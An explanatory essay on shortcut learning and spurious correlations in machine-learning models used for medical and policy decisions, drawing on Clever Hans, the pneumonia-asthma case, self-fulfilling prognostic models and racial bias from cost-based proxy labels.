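# Mistaking spurious patterns in AI systems for genuine understanding in high-stakes decisions

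## How a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

A machine-learning model finds regularities in past examples and uses them to predict new cases. Some of those regularities have little to do with what the user wants to know. For example, a model that reads X-rays may detect which hospital made the image. If one hospital treats more sick patients than another, that alone will predict illness fairly well. The model's predictions are then accurate, but this is poor evidence that it can recognise disease. People who mistake this kind of accuracy for understanding may rely on it when they treat patients or investigate citizens. Researchers call the problem spurious correlation, shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse), among other names.

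Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic with a counting frame, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot and seemed able to add, read and tell the date. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a professor of sense physiology, examined the horse. Members watched different parts of von Osten's body, such as his head and right hand, for signals to Hans and found none.

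Controlled tests followed that autumn, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the full results in *Clever Hans* (1907). The tests varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse, Hans, could see the questioner. When Hans faced a number card that nobody else present could see, he tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. Wearing large blinders, he gave 2 right answers out of 35, compared with 89% of 56 when he could see the questioner.

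The horse Hans was responding to his questioners' posture. Without realizing it, they leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right count, which stopped him. Pfungst then produced the signal on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

An earlier round of tests could easily have hidden Hans's reliance on visual clues because the blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether the horse had looked around them, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these as tests without sight, which would suggest that Hans needed no visual clue at all. If a test only partly removes a clue, it can fail to show that a performance depends on it.

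### The basic terms

A *spurious pattern* is a statistical association that helps prediction in the data at hand but does not reflect the relation the user cares about, so it may vanish or reverse in other data. The link between a questioner's posture and the right answer was one example. A spurious pattern becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it. Most large datasets contain spurious patterns, so finding one does not prove that the model uses it.

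The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes two main origins of such patterns. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a watery background helps to tell the two apart in photographs. Others arise when people collect the data. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, it predicts the label perfectly. The *label* is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, here "waterbird" or "landbird", and it may differ from what the decision is about.

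A *confounder* is a factor that influences both an input and the outcome, making them correlated without one causing the other. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two are therefore correlated, but lighting a beach with floodlights would not change the tides. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" loosely, for any feature that serves as a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

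A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. People usually discover shortcuts when a shift breaks the pattern the model relied on, although the shortcuts may have been causing errors for some patients all along.

### Why training rewards any clue that works

Most predictive models learn in the same way. A developer gathers examples, each with an input *x* and a label *y*. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights, and for each input it returns a prediction *f*(*x*). A loss function measures how far that prediction lies from the label. The training algorithm then changes the weights a little, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all *n* examples:

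average loss = (1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation trains a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its average error on the training data. The formula for that error does not include where the predictive information comes from. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) concludes from this that, within a single source of data, training does not reward a model for separating causal features from spurious ones.

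An invented example shows how much a model can reduce its loss by reading only the hospital's mark on an X-ray. Hospital A has 400 sick patients in 1,000, and hospital B has 50 in 1,000. The hospitals serve different districts, and the disease is more common in A's. District is a confounder because it affects both a patient's risk and which hospital's mark appears on the X-ray. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for sick, 0 for healthy). A model with no information does best by predicting the overall rate, 22.5%, for everyone, and its average loss is 0.174. A model that reads only the hospital mark can predict 40% for A's patients and 5% for B's, reducing the loss to 0.144. Because this cuts the loss by about 18% without using any information from the lungs, training will lead the model to use the mark.

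The lungs also contain real signs of disease, and a model can lower its loss further by using them along with the clue. Many trained models probably use both. How much weight a model gives the clue depends partly on how easy each kind of evidence is to learn.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the classic statement of the problem, illustrates it with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It learned location. When the researchers removed the link between location and object, the network did no better than guessing.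 They add that a convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use, so which clues are easy to learn depends on the network as well as the data.

Models come to rely on the easy clue because training moves in small steps, and the early steps go mostly towards whatever lowers the loss fastest. Once that clue gets most examples right, little loss remains, so there is less pressure to learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

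Theorists have since proved versions of this for simplified cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training whenever

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious one agrees with the label. If the clue agrees with the label nine times in ten, the bracket equals 0.8, and the clue gets ahead if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the real evidence. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) treats a case where the true rule is awkward. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input is any use alone, while a spurious clue in the same data works by itself. In a two-layer network the clue competes with the true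 rule and eventually suppresses it.

A larger dataset may or may not lead a model to learn the real rule instead of a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best model minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the model. A more complicated rule takes a fixed number of extra bits to describe, while the bits it saves in describing the data grow with every example. If the real rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves a tenth of a bit per patient, the two break even at 10,000 patients, and the real rule is favoured beyond that. If the shortcut predicts the labels just as well, the real rule saves nothing, and no amount of similar data will make the model switch to it. The theory also predicts that in some regimes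 extra data does harm, because it makes complex but unreliable cues worth learning.

Deep networks have a strong tendency to learn simple clues first, and Delzer and Bender (2026) still treat this as a central weakness in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites cases in which models relied on the spurious pattern even though it was no easier to learn, and others in which they relied on it because the real evidence was noisier. The explanation for the tendency is also open to doubt. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, but notes that the real preference may be for patterns that occur often, which in most data happen to be the simple ones. Under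 either explanation, a frequent, easily read clue is the first thing to suspect when judging a model.

### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose it

Developers test a model on data they set aside at random before training. This catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones, but it does not catch shortcuts. A random split puts the same patterns in both sets, so a rule that exploits a spurious pattern in the training data works equally well on the test data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in the stars and moons data, the shape, pixel and location rules all pass such a test, so developers cannot tell from the score which one a model has learned. The validation data that developers use to choose among candidate models has the same problem. Delzer and Bender observe that scores therefore stay high through selection and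 evaluation, then drop after deployment.

The usual score for a medical classifier is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

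The model that reads only the hospital mark gives every patient at A a higher score than every patient at B. Across both hospitals there are 450 sick patients and 1,550 healthy ones, which makes 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The model ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, which happens in 400 × 950 = 380,000 pairs. It ranks a pair wrongly when the sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, which happens in 50 × 600 = 30,000 pairs. In the other 287,500 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score. AUROC counts each of these ties as half a correct pair, which adds 143,750. The AUROC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or about 0.75.

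| Test population | Sick patient scores higher | Tied | Healthy patient scores higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 380,000 pairs | 287,500 | 30,000 | 0.75 |
| Hospital A alone | 0 | 240,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hospital B alone | 0 | 47,500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pooled, with illness rates swapped | 30,000 | 287,500 | 380,000 | 0.25 |

Any random test split of the pooled data will again give an AUROC of roughly 0.75, however large the split is. Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A doctor at hospital A who uses the model to compare two patients learns nothing about which of them is ill, despite the published figure of 0.75. Pneumonia models trained on real chest X-rays have relied on hospital markings in a similar way.

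If the rates swap, so that A has 50 sick patients in 1,000 and B has 400, the unchanged model still scores A's patients higher. The numbers of correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs also swap, and the AUROC falls to about 0.25. The average squared loss rises from 0.144 to 0.266, above the 0.174 that comes from giving everyone the same score. A complete reversal is an extreme case, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but a smaller shift in that direction also lowers the AUROC. If the two rates became equal, the pooled AUROC would be 0.5.

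Unlike this model, most real models that use a shortcut don't rely on it alone. A model that uses both the mark and some true signs of disease will score above 0.5 within each hospital and higher on the pooled data, where the mark adds to its score. The pooled score then overstates how well the model can help a doctor choose between patients on one ward, and nobody can tell by how much from that score alone.

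### Predicting well, using the right evidence, and understanding

People who see a high score tend to confuse three claims. The first is that the model predicts well on particular data, which a properly conducted test on those data settles. Hans predicted very well whenever a questioner who knew the answer stood in view. The second is that the model uses the right evidence, meaning that the right features of the input drive its output. A score on data from the same source cannot settle this, because a model can get the same score using the wrong evidence. The third, that the model understands, is a stronger claim than either.

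Saying that a model relies on the wrong reason requires a standard for what counts as a right one, and researchers do not share a single standard. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers rarely deal with causes directly when they call a pattern spurious. Researchers also use the term for a pattern that is irrelevant to the task, that fails to hold on new data, that a human would not use, or that does harm when used.

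These senses of "spurious" differ and sometimes conflict. The amount of light at night does not cause the tides, but it predicts them reliably. In online comments, mentions of minority groups have a lasting association with abuse because those groups attract so much of it. A filter that relies on this association will also penalize innocent mentions, so the pattern is spurious by the harm standard even though it holds on new data. Requiring a model to reason like a human is odd when its purpose is to find what doctors miss, and in hiring that requirement can import the prejudices of human recruiters. Even the requirement that a pattern hold on new data needs a limit, because no correlation holds in every conceivable population.

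Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what developers and users expect, and is seldom a property of the data alone. That seems right about whether a pattern is relevant or harmful. The hospital mark does not help a doctor choose between two patients on one ward, but it can reasonably guide an official dividing nurses between the two hospitals. However, expectations do not determine whether a pattern will hold at the next hospital, which can be tested. Before asking whether a model's evidence is right, anyone relying on it should therefore state the decision and where the model will be used. Whether the evidence must also be causal is a separate dispute, and depends on the decision.

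A model can rely on a real feature of an object and still not understand what the object is. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard image networks rely heavily on surface texture and largely ignore overall shape, so they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as "elephant". Texture is a real attribute of an animal, unlike the grass behind a cow, but these networks identify the animal mostly by that one attribute.

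Decision-makers need a definition of "understanding" that can be checked. A workable one is that a model's correct answers persist when irrelevant clues change, and its answers change as they should when the relevant facts change. Hans failed both tests. His answer changed from 7 to 14 when the questioner made a longer bow, and when nobody could see the card, changing the number on it did not bring a new correct answer. The hospital-mark model also fails both. Its score drops when hospital B's mark is put on an X-ray from hospital A, although the lungs are the same, and it does not change when diseased lungs replace healthy ones under the same mark.

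Both parts of the test are necessary. A model that calls everyone healthy never changes its answer because of an irrelevant clue, so it would pass the first part on every healthy patient. Some trained networks have a corresponding fault, which Geirhos and colleagues call "excessive invariance". They ignore nearly everything a person would use to classify an image, so their answer can stay the same even when the image changes beyond recognition. Checks that only add noise or swap backgrounds will miss this fault because they never alter the facts that should affect the answer.

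Understanding in this sense does not require a model to reason as people do, and the definition leaves open whether a model has any inner grasp of its subject. Such understanding comes in degrees, and passing a test shows it only for the changes that the testers tried. The commission of September 1904 looked carefully and honestly for the signals that trainers were known to use, but Hans was responding to one that nobody had yet described. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology, Morgan's Canon, under which an observer should not credit a high-level ability where a simpler process would explain the behaviour. They do not deny that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities, but the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act on the model's output.

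## Deciding whether the decision needs a prediction or a cause

The first step in checking a model is to write down what people will do with its output. For example, a model might estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. An insurer can use the estimates to decide how much money to set aside. Setting aside money doesn't change anyone's treatment, so the insurer needs only an accurate forecast. A hospital can use the same estimates to choose which patients to admit. That choice changes the patients' care, which changes the risk the model estimated. A researcher might publish one of the model's patterns as a discovery, for example that some condition protects people against pneumonia. That is a claim about causes, and it can be false even if all the model's forecasts are accurate.

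Statisticians write P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of an outcome *Y* among cases where they observe *X*, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability of *Y* if someone brings *X* about. If *X* is treatment at home and *Y* is death, the first probability is low because doctors mostly send home the patients who look well. The death rate would be higher if a new rule also sent home patients whom doctors would have admitted. Fokoué stresses that neither more data nor a bigger model can turn the first probability into the second. That requires an experiment or an added assumption about causes.

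The written statement should specify the action, the people it applies to and what would happen to them otherwise. "The model will support admission decisions" is too vague. "Patients with a predicted risk below 6% will go home with antibiotics instead of entering hospital" shows that the hospital needs to know how those patients would fare at home.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

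In the 1990s, a research project in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted risk factors), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. They had data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, from 78 American hospitals. The data included 46 findings for each patient, one of them a history of asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

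To suit their plan, the researchers measured the death rate among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. With every method they used, when the model picked out about 30% of patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of that group died.

The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low-risk. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) met this target by making the rule-learning program treat a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. Of the 1,521 test patients the resulting rules rated low-risk, 15 died. These rules were much better for the clinicians' purpose than a set that rated almost everyone low-risk, even though they classified only 45% of patients correctly overall, compared with 90% for the other set.

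But every patient in the database had been in hospital, so Ambrosino and colleagues had to assume that inpatients with a very low death rate would do no worse at home. They stated this assumption openly and planned to check it on a second dataset that included outpatients.

For patients with asthma, the assumption was probably wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team took the rule to its doctors. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted such patients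 at once, often straight to intensive care, and this fast, aggressive care had apparently lowered their death rate below that of other patients. People with asthma may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

An invented example shows how acting on this accurate pattern could kill people. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. The asthma patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. The other patients get usual care and 11% of them die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. The hospital is short of beds, so it decides to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%.

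| Patients | Deaths under existing care | Deaths if asthma patients go home |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| 9,000 without asthma | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |
| All 10,000 | 1,040 (10.4%) | 1,190 (11.9%) |

The policy sends home all the asthma patients and nobody else, and 150 more people die. The model correctly estimated a 5% risk for asthma patients in intensive care, but the hospital needed to know their risk at home, which was 20%. The 20% appears nowhere in the records because no asthma patient in them went home. More records of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't help anyone estimate the 20%. Even *external validation*, a test on data from another place or time, could confirm the model's accuracy if doctors there also rushed asthma patients into intensive care.

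Nobody on the real project found out how asthma patients would have fared at home. The doctors' explanation was a judgement from experience. If some asthma patients survived because they came in early with milder illness, sending them home would be less dangerous than if intensive care were the only reason they survived. The team could not tell from the hospital records how much each factor mattered. But a team that cannot rule out a large danger to an identifiable group has good reason not to send that group home.

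No patient came to harm, because the team decided against using the neural network. It was their most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team assumed the network had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected that fault, but they could not read the network to find others like it. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them low-risk as well. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

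Later work suggests that the team was right to worry. Caruana and colleagues used data from the same 14,199 patients to fit a newer kind of readable model, which draws a separate risk curve for each finding. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the team had not noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

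An insurer would have no reason to correct the asthma pattern. Caruana points out that a model that includes it will forecast deaths more accurately, which helps an insurer set prices and reserves. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

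### When a forecast is enough

A correlation can be enough for a decision that does not affect the thing being predicted. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The chance of rain is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella will not affect the weather.

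They express the difference in one equation. If π is the payoff, *X* the action and *Y* the outcome, then the gain from doing a little more of *X* is

dπ/d*X* = ∂π/∂*X* + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The term ∂π/∂*X* is the direct payoff of the action, which can depend on the outcome *Y*. An umbrella is worth carrying if it rains and a nuisance otherwise, so estimating this term requires a forecast of *Y*. The rest of the equation is the effect of the action on the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters. This is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, but the only reason to pay for the rain dance is that it might cause rain.

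Kleinberg and colleagues argue that researchers on public policy had concentrated on causal questions and neglected important decisions that depend on prediction, as the decision to carry an umbrella does. One of their examples is hip and knee replacement in older people. Patients benefit only after months of painful recovery, so a patient who soon dies of something else suffers through the recovery and gets little benefit. To avoid such operations, a surgeon needs a forecast of who will die soon. It does not matter whether the signs used in the forecast cause death or merely accompany it.

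Many forecasts would be worse if they could use only causes. A doctor diagnosing an illness, for example, would have to ignore its symptoms, because symptoms are effects of the illness.

People who prefer causal features also argue that causes keep predicting the outcome when a model is used in a new place, while other correlations break down. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks using tables of data about people, such as predicting who has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. They searched the research literature for features that almost certainly influence the outcome, which for diabetes included education and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also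 follow from its treatment. They set aside high blood pressure as an effect of the disease.

Models that used every available feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both on the groups they were trained on and on new ones. In seven tasks, models limited to clearly causal features did little more than give the most common answer every time. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relations did no better. The researchers tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and a subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, which predicted whether pupils would answer a question correctly. The winning subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of pupils' success.

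Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what these results show. They looked at three tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind, and found that many of the features labelled causal had the least stable relationships with the outcome. In predicting income, for example, the relationship changed considerably for place of birth and race, but hardly changed for many of the non-causal features. They conclude that some labels were wrong or that unmeasured confounders were present. In either case, the original experiment did not test what happens when causal relations hold steady and other correlations shift.

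They simulated that situation with the formula

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b**·**r**) + noise

where *x* is a causal feature, **r** is a set of non-causal ones, and *s* controls how the non-causal features relate to the outcome. They trained models with *s* = 1. When *s* was still 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better than the one with *x* alone. When *s* became −1, so that the non-causal relationship reversed, the model with *x* alone did better.

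The same formula gives the point at which the model that uses only *x* becomes more accurate than the model that uses everything. Suppose that *x* and **r** are independent and average zero, that the noise has a variance of 1, and that *V* is the variance of **b**·**r**. With plenty of training data, the model that uses everything has an average squared error of (1 − *s*)²*V* + 1 in the new setting, and the model that uses only *x* has an error of *s*²*V* + 1. The first error is smaller whenever *s* is above one half, so in this simple case a non-causal clue is worth keeping until it has lost half its strength. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

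Fokoué disagrees, offering a theorem that only causal features can keep a model's error low in every possible setting. But the proof counts any feature with an unchanging relationship to the outcome as causal, so it rules out by definition stable non-causal relationships, such as that between moonlight and the tides. Few users need a model that works in every possible setting. An insurer, for example, needs one that works for next year's customers. For a pure forecast, Nastl and Hardt's advice to use all the features is the better default, provided the user checks the model on data from where it will operate and keeps checking. The evidence for this advice comes from tabular data about people and may not apply to images, where a model can learn from a hospital's marks in them.

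Nastl and Hardt do not claim that the advice covers every task. They say causal methods may well do better at predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and they cite the asthma case. Their experiments compared groups of people, but no one used the model's predictions to change how those people were treated.

### When acting on the prediction changes the outcome

Many decisions need both a forecast and a causal estimate. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Suppose such a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. Treating 100 people with a 20% risk then prevents five heart attacks, while treating 100 people with a 4% risk prevents one. The forecast shows who would benefit most, but only because trials have established what the drug does. The forecast must also predict the risk without the drug. If many high-risk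 people in the training records were already taking it, the model will underestimate the risk for similar people who aren't.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations often predict an outcome without asking how their decision would change it. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and selected eight consequential systems for close study, including COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. One of their objections is that an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision, because the decision affects what happens. A defendant with a high predicted chance of missing a court date might turn up if sent a text message or given a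 lift. A judge cannot tell from the prediction alone whether to detain the person, send a reminder or do nothing.

Their other objections include poor labels, distribution shift and the difficulty of contesting a decision. They find that these apply to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them, so they want developers to have to show that a system does no harm. Kleinberg and colleagues could fairly reply that a judge without a model is also making a forecast, often a worse one. That is a reason to compare decisions made with the model and without it, and a high AUROC is not evidence of which are better. The burden of proof should be heaviest where a decision takes away care or liberty, because the people who lose them cannot easily undo the harm.

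A model that stays accurate after a hospital adopts it may still be doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only patients with a good chance of living another six months, and builds a model to predict this from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. The centre therefore ends up treating the patients who benefit less and denying treatment to those it would have helped.

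A hypothetical centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the centre treats everyone, a model that gives the slow group a higher chance of survival has an AUROC of 0.60. When the centre stops treating the fast group, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises to 0.71. The centre has made the prediction come true by withholding treatment, but anyone who monitors only the AUROC will think the model has improved.

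In the pneumonia example, AUROC falls instead. A model that uses only whether a patient has asthma has an AUROC of about 0.53 under existing care. Once the hospital sends asthma patients home, this falls to 0.46, because the supposedly safe group now has the higher death rate. Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors treat the people at highest risk of heart attacks and the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks and the original predictions look less accurate. If the hospital then withdrew the model, patients would lose that benefit.

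Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting where one yes-or-no feature splits patients into two groups. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only one group. If the policy treats the group at high risk of a bad outcome, a rise in AUROC is a sign of harm when nobody was treated before, and a fall is a sign of harm when everybody was. Both signs reverse if the policy instead treats the group with a good outlook. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC, sometimes by more than 0.1. Nobody knows how often this happens in real hospitals, but the setting is realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile.

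*Calibration*, the match between predicted risks and observed rates, also does not show whether using a model helps patients. In the same simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated after a hospital adopts it only if the hospital changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of the fast group will survive, and after the change only 20% do. That gap shows that something has changed, but a useful model would also produce a gap, so the user has to check whether patients did better or worse.

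The most direct evidence comes from a cluster randomised trial. Researchers pick at random which doctors or wards can use the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other patients. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a model is cheaper, but other changes in care at the same time can distort the result. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that anyone who planned to treat patients at home on a model's advice should test it first, preferably in randomised trials.

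A trial should come after a review by people who know the work. For each group that the model rates low-risk, they can ask what care the group received in the past and whether the new policy would take that care away. In Pittsburgh, doctors recognised the asthma problem at a meeting, once they had a rule they could read.

### When the pattern itself is the finding

A researcher who concluded from the asthma rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia would be wrong, even though the forecasts were right. The records showed only that patients with asthma died less often under the care they received. Caruana and colleagues say that their readable model is not causal and that experts have to work out the reasons behind its patterns.

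Their model of pneumonia risk shows how uncertain those reasons can be. Risk jumps slightly at about ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity, insurance or access to care. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the model. They propose fitting the model to another sample to see whether the second jump persists. That would show whether the jump is real, but not what causes it.

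Software that searches data for causes does not remove the need for other evidence. Nastl and Hardt ran three such algorithms, and in most tasks the algorithms found no causes. One identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the researchers regard it as a result.

### Evidence to ask for

The table assumes that the label records the outcome people care about. This assumption fails when, for example, the cost of someone's care is used to measure how ill they are.

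| Use of the output | What the user needs to know | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting something that the decision will not affect, such as an insurer's future claims | How likely the outcome is as things stand | Accuracy and calibration on recent data from the place of use, with repeated checks |
| Choosing who gets a treatment that already has a proven effect | The risk without treatment, and how much treatment lowers it for people like these | A forecast that accounts for past treatment, and trials that cover the relevant groups |
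| Withdrawing care, detaining someone or otherwise changing what happens to them | The outcome under each available option | A randomised comparison of decisions with and without the model, or a causal estimate with its assumptions stated |
| Publishing a claim about how the world works | Whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome | An experiment, or a causal analysis that tests other explanations |

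## Checking what the training label measures

A model can predict its label accurately and still mislead its users, because the label may not measure what they are deciding about. Databases rarely record how ill someone is or whether someone is honest, so developers train on a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for a quantity that is hard to measure. For example, they may use the cost of a patient's care to represent how ill the patient is. The model learns whatever predicts the proxy, including the factors that make the proxy differ from the quantity it replaces.

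Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on one group of patients and $1,600 on another, because patients in the second group find it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give the same score, $8,000, to a patient with four illnesses in the first group and a patient with five in the second. At any given score, patients in the second group have 25% more illnesses. The cost forecasts are correct for both groups, so, as with the asthma patients, more data or external validation at a similar hospital would not reveal the problem.

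Anyone who relies on a model can check its label in four steps:

1. Name the quantity of interest in words that do not come from the database. "Total cost next year" is a column heading, while "how much this patient needs extra care" is a reason to act.
2. Trace the label to whoever recorded it, and find out when and why they did so. A hospital that trains a sepsis alert on the time when doctors began treatment, for example, will partly be predicting the doctors' suspicions.
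3. Ask whose cases nobody recorded.
4. Compare the score with an independent measure of the quantity of interest, separately for each group that the label may misrepresent.

### A care programme that selected patients by cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made this comparison for a commercial algorithm used across the United States. Health systems use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

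The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the current year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

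The researchers tested the score's calibration by race. For an outcome *Y* and a score *R*, they asked whether

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When *Y* was cost, the two sides nearly matched. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who compared the algorithm only with its own label would have found little sign of bias.

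When *Y* was health, the two sides differed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

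The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other explanations, such as transport, work and child care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. Because the algorithm predicted costs, this existing difference in spending led to Black patients being offered less help.

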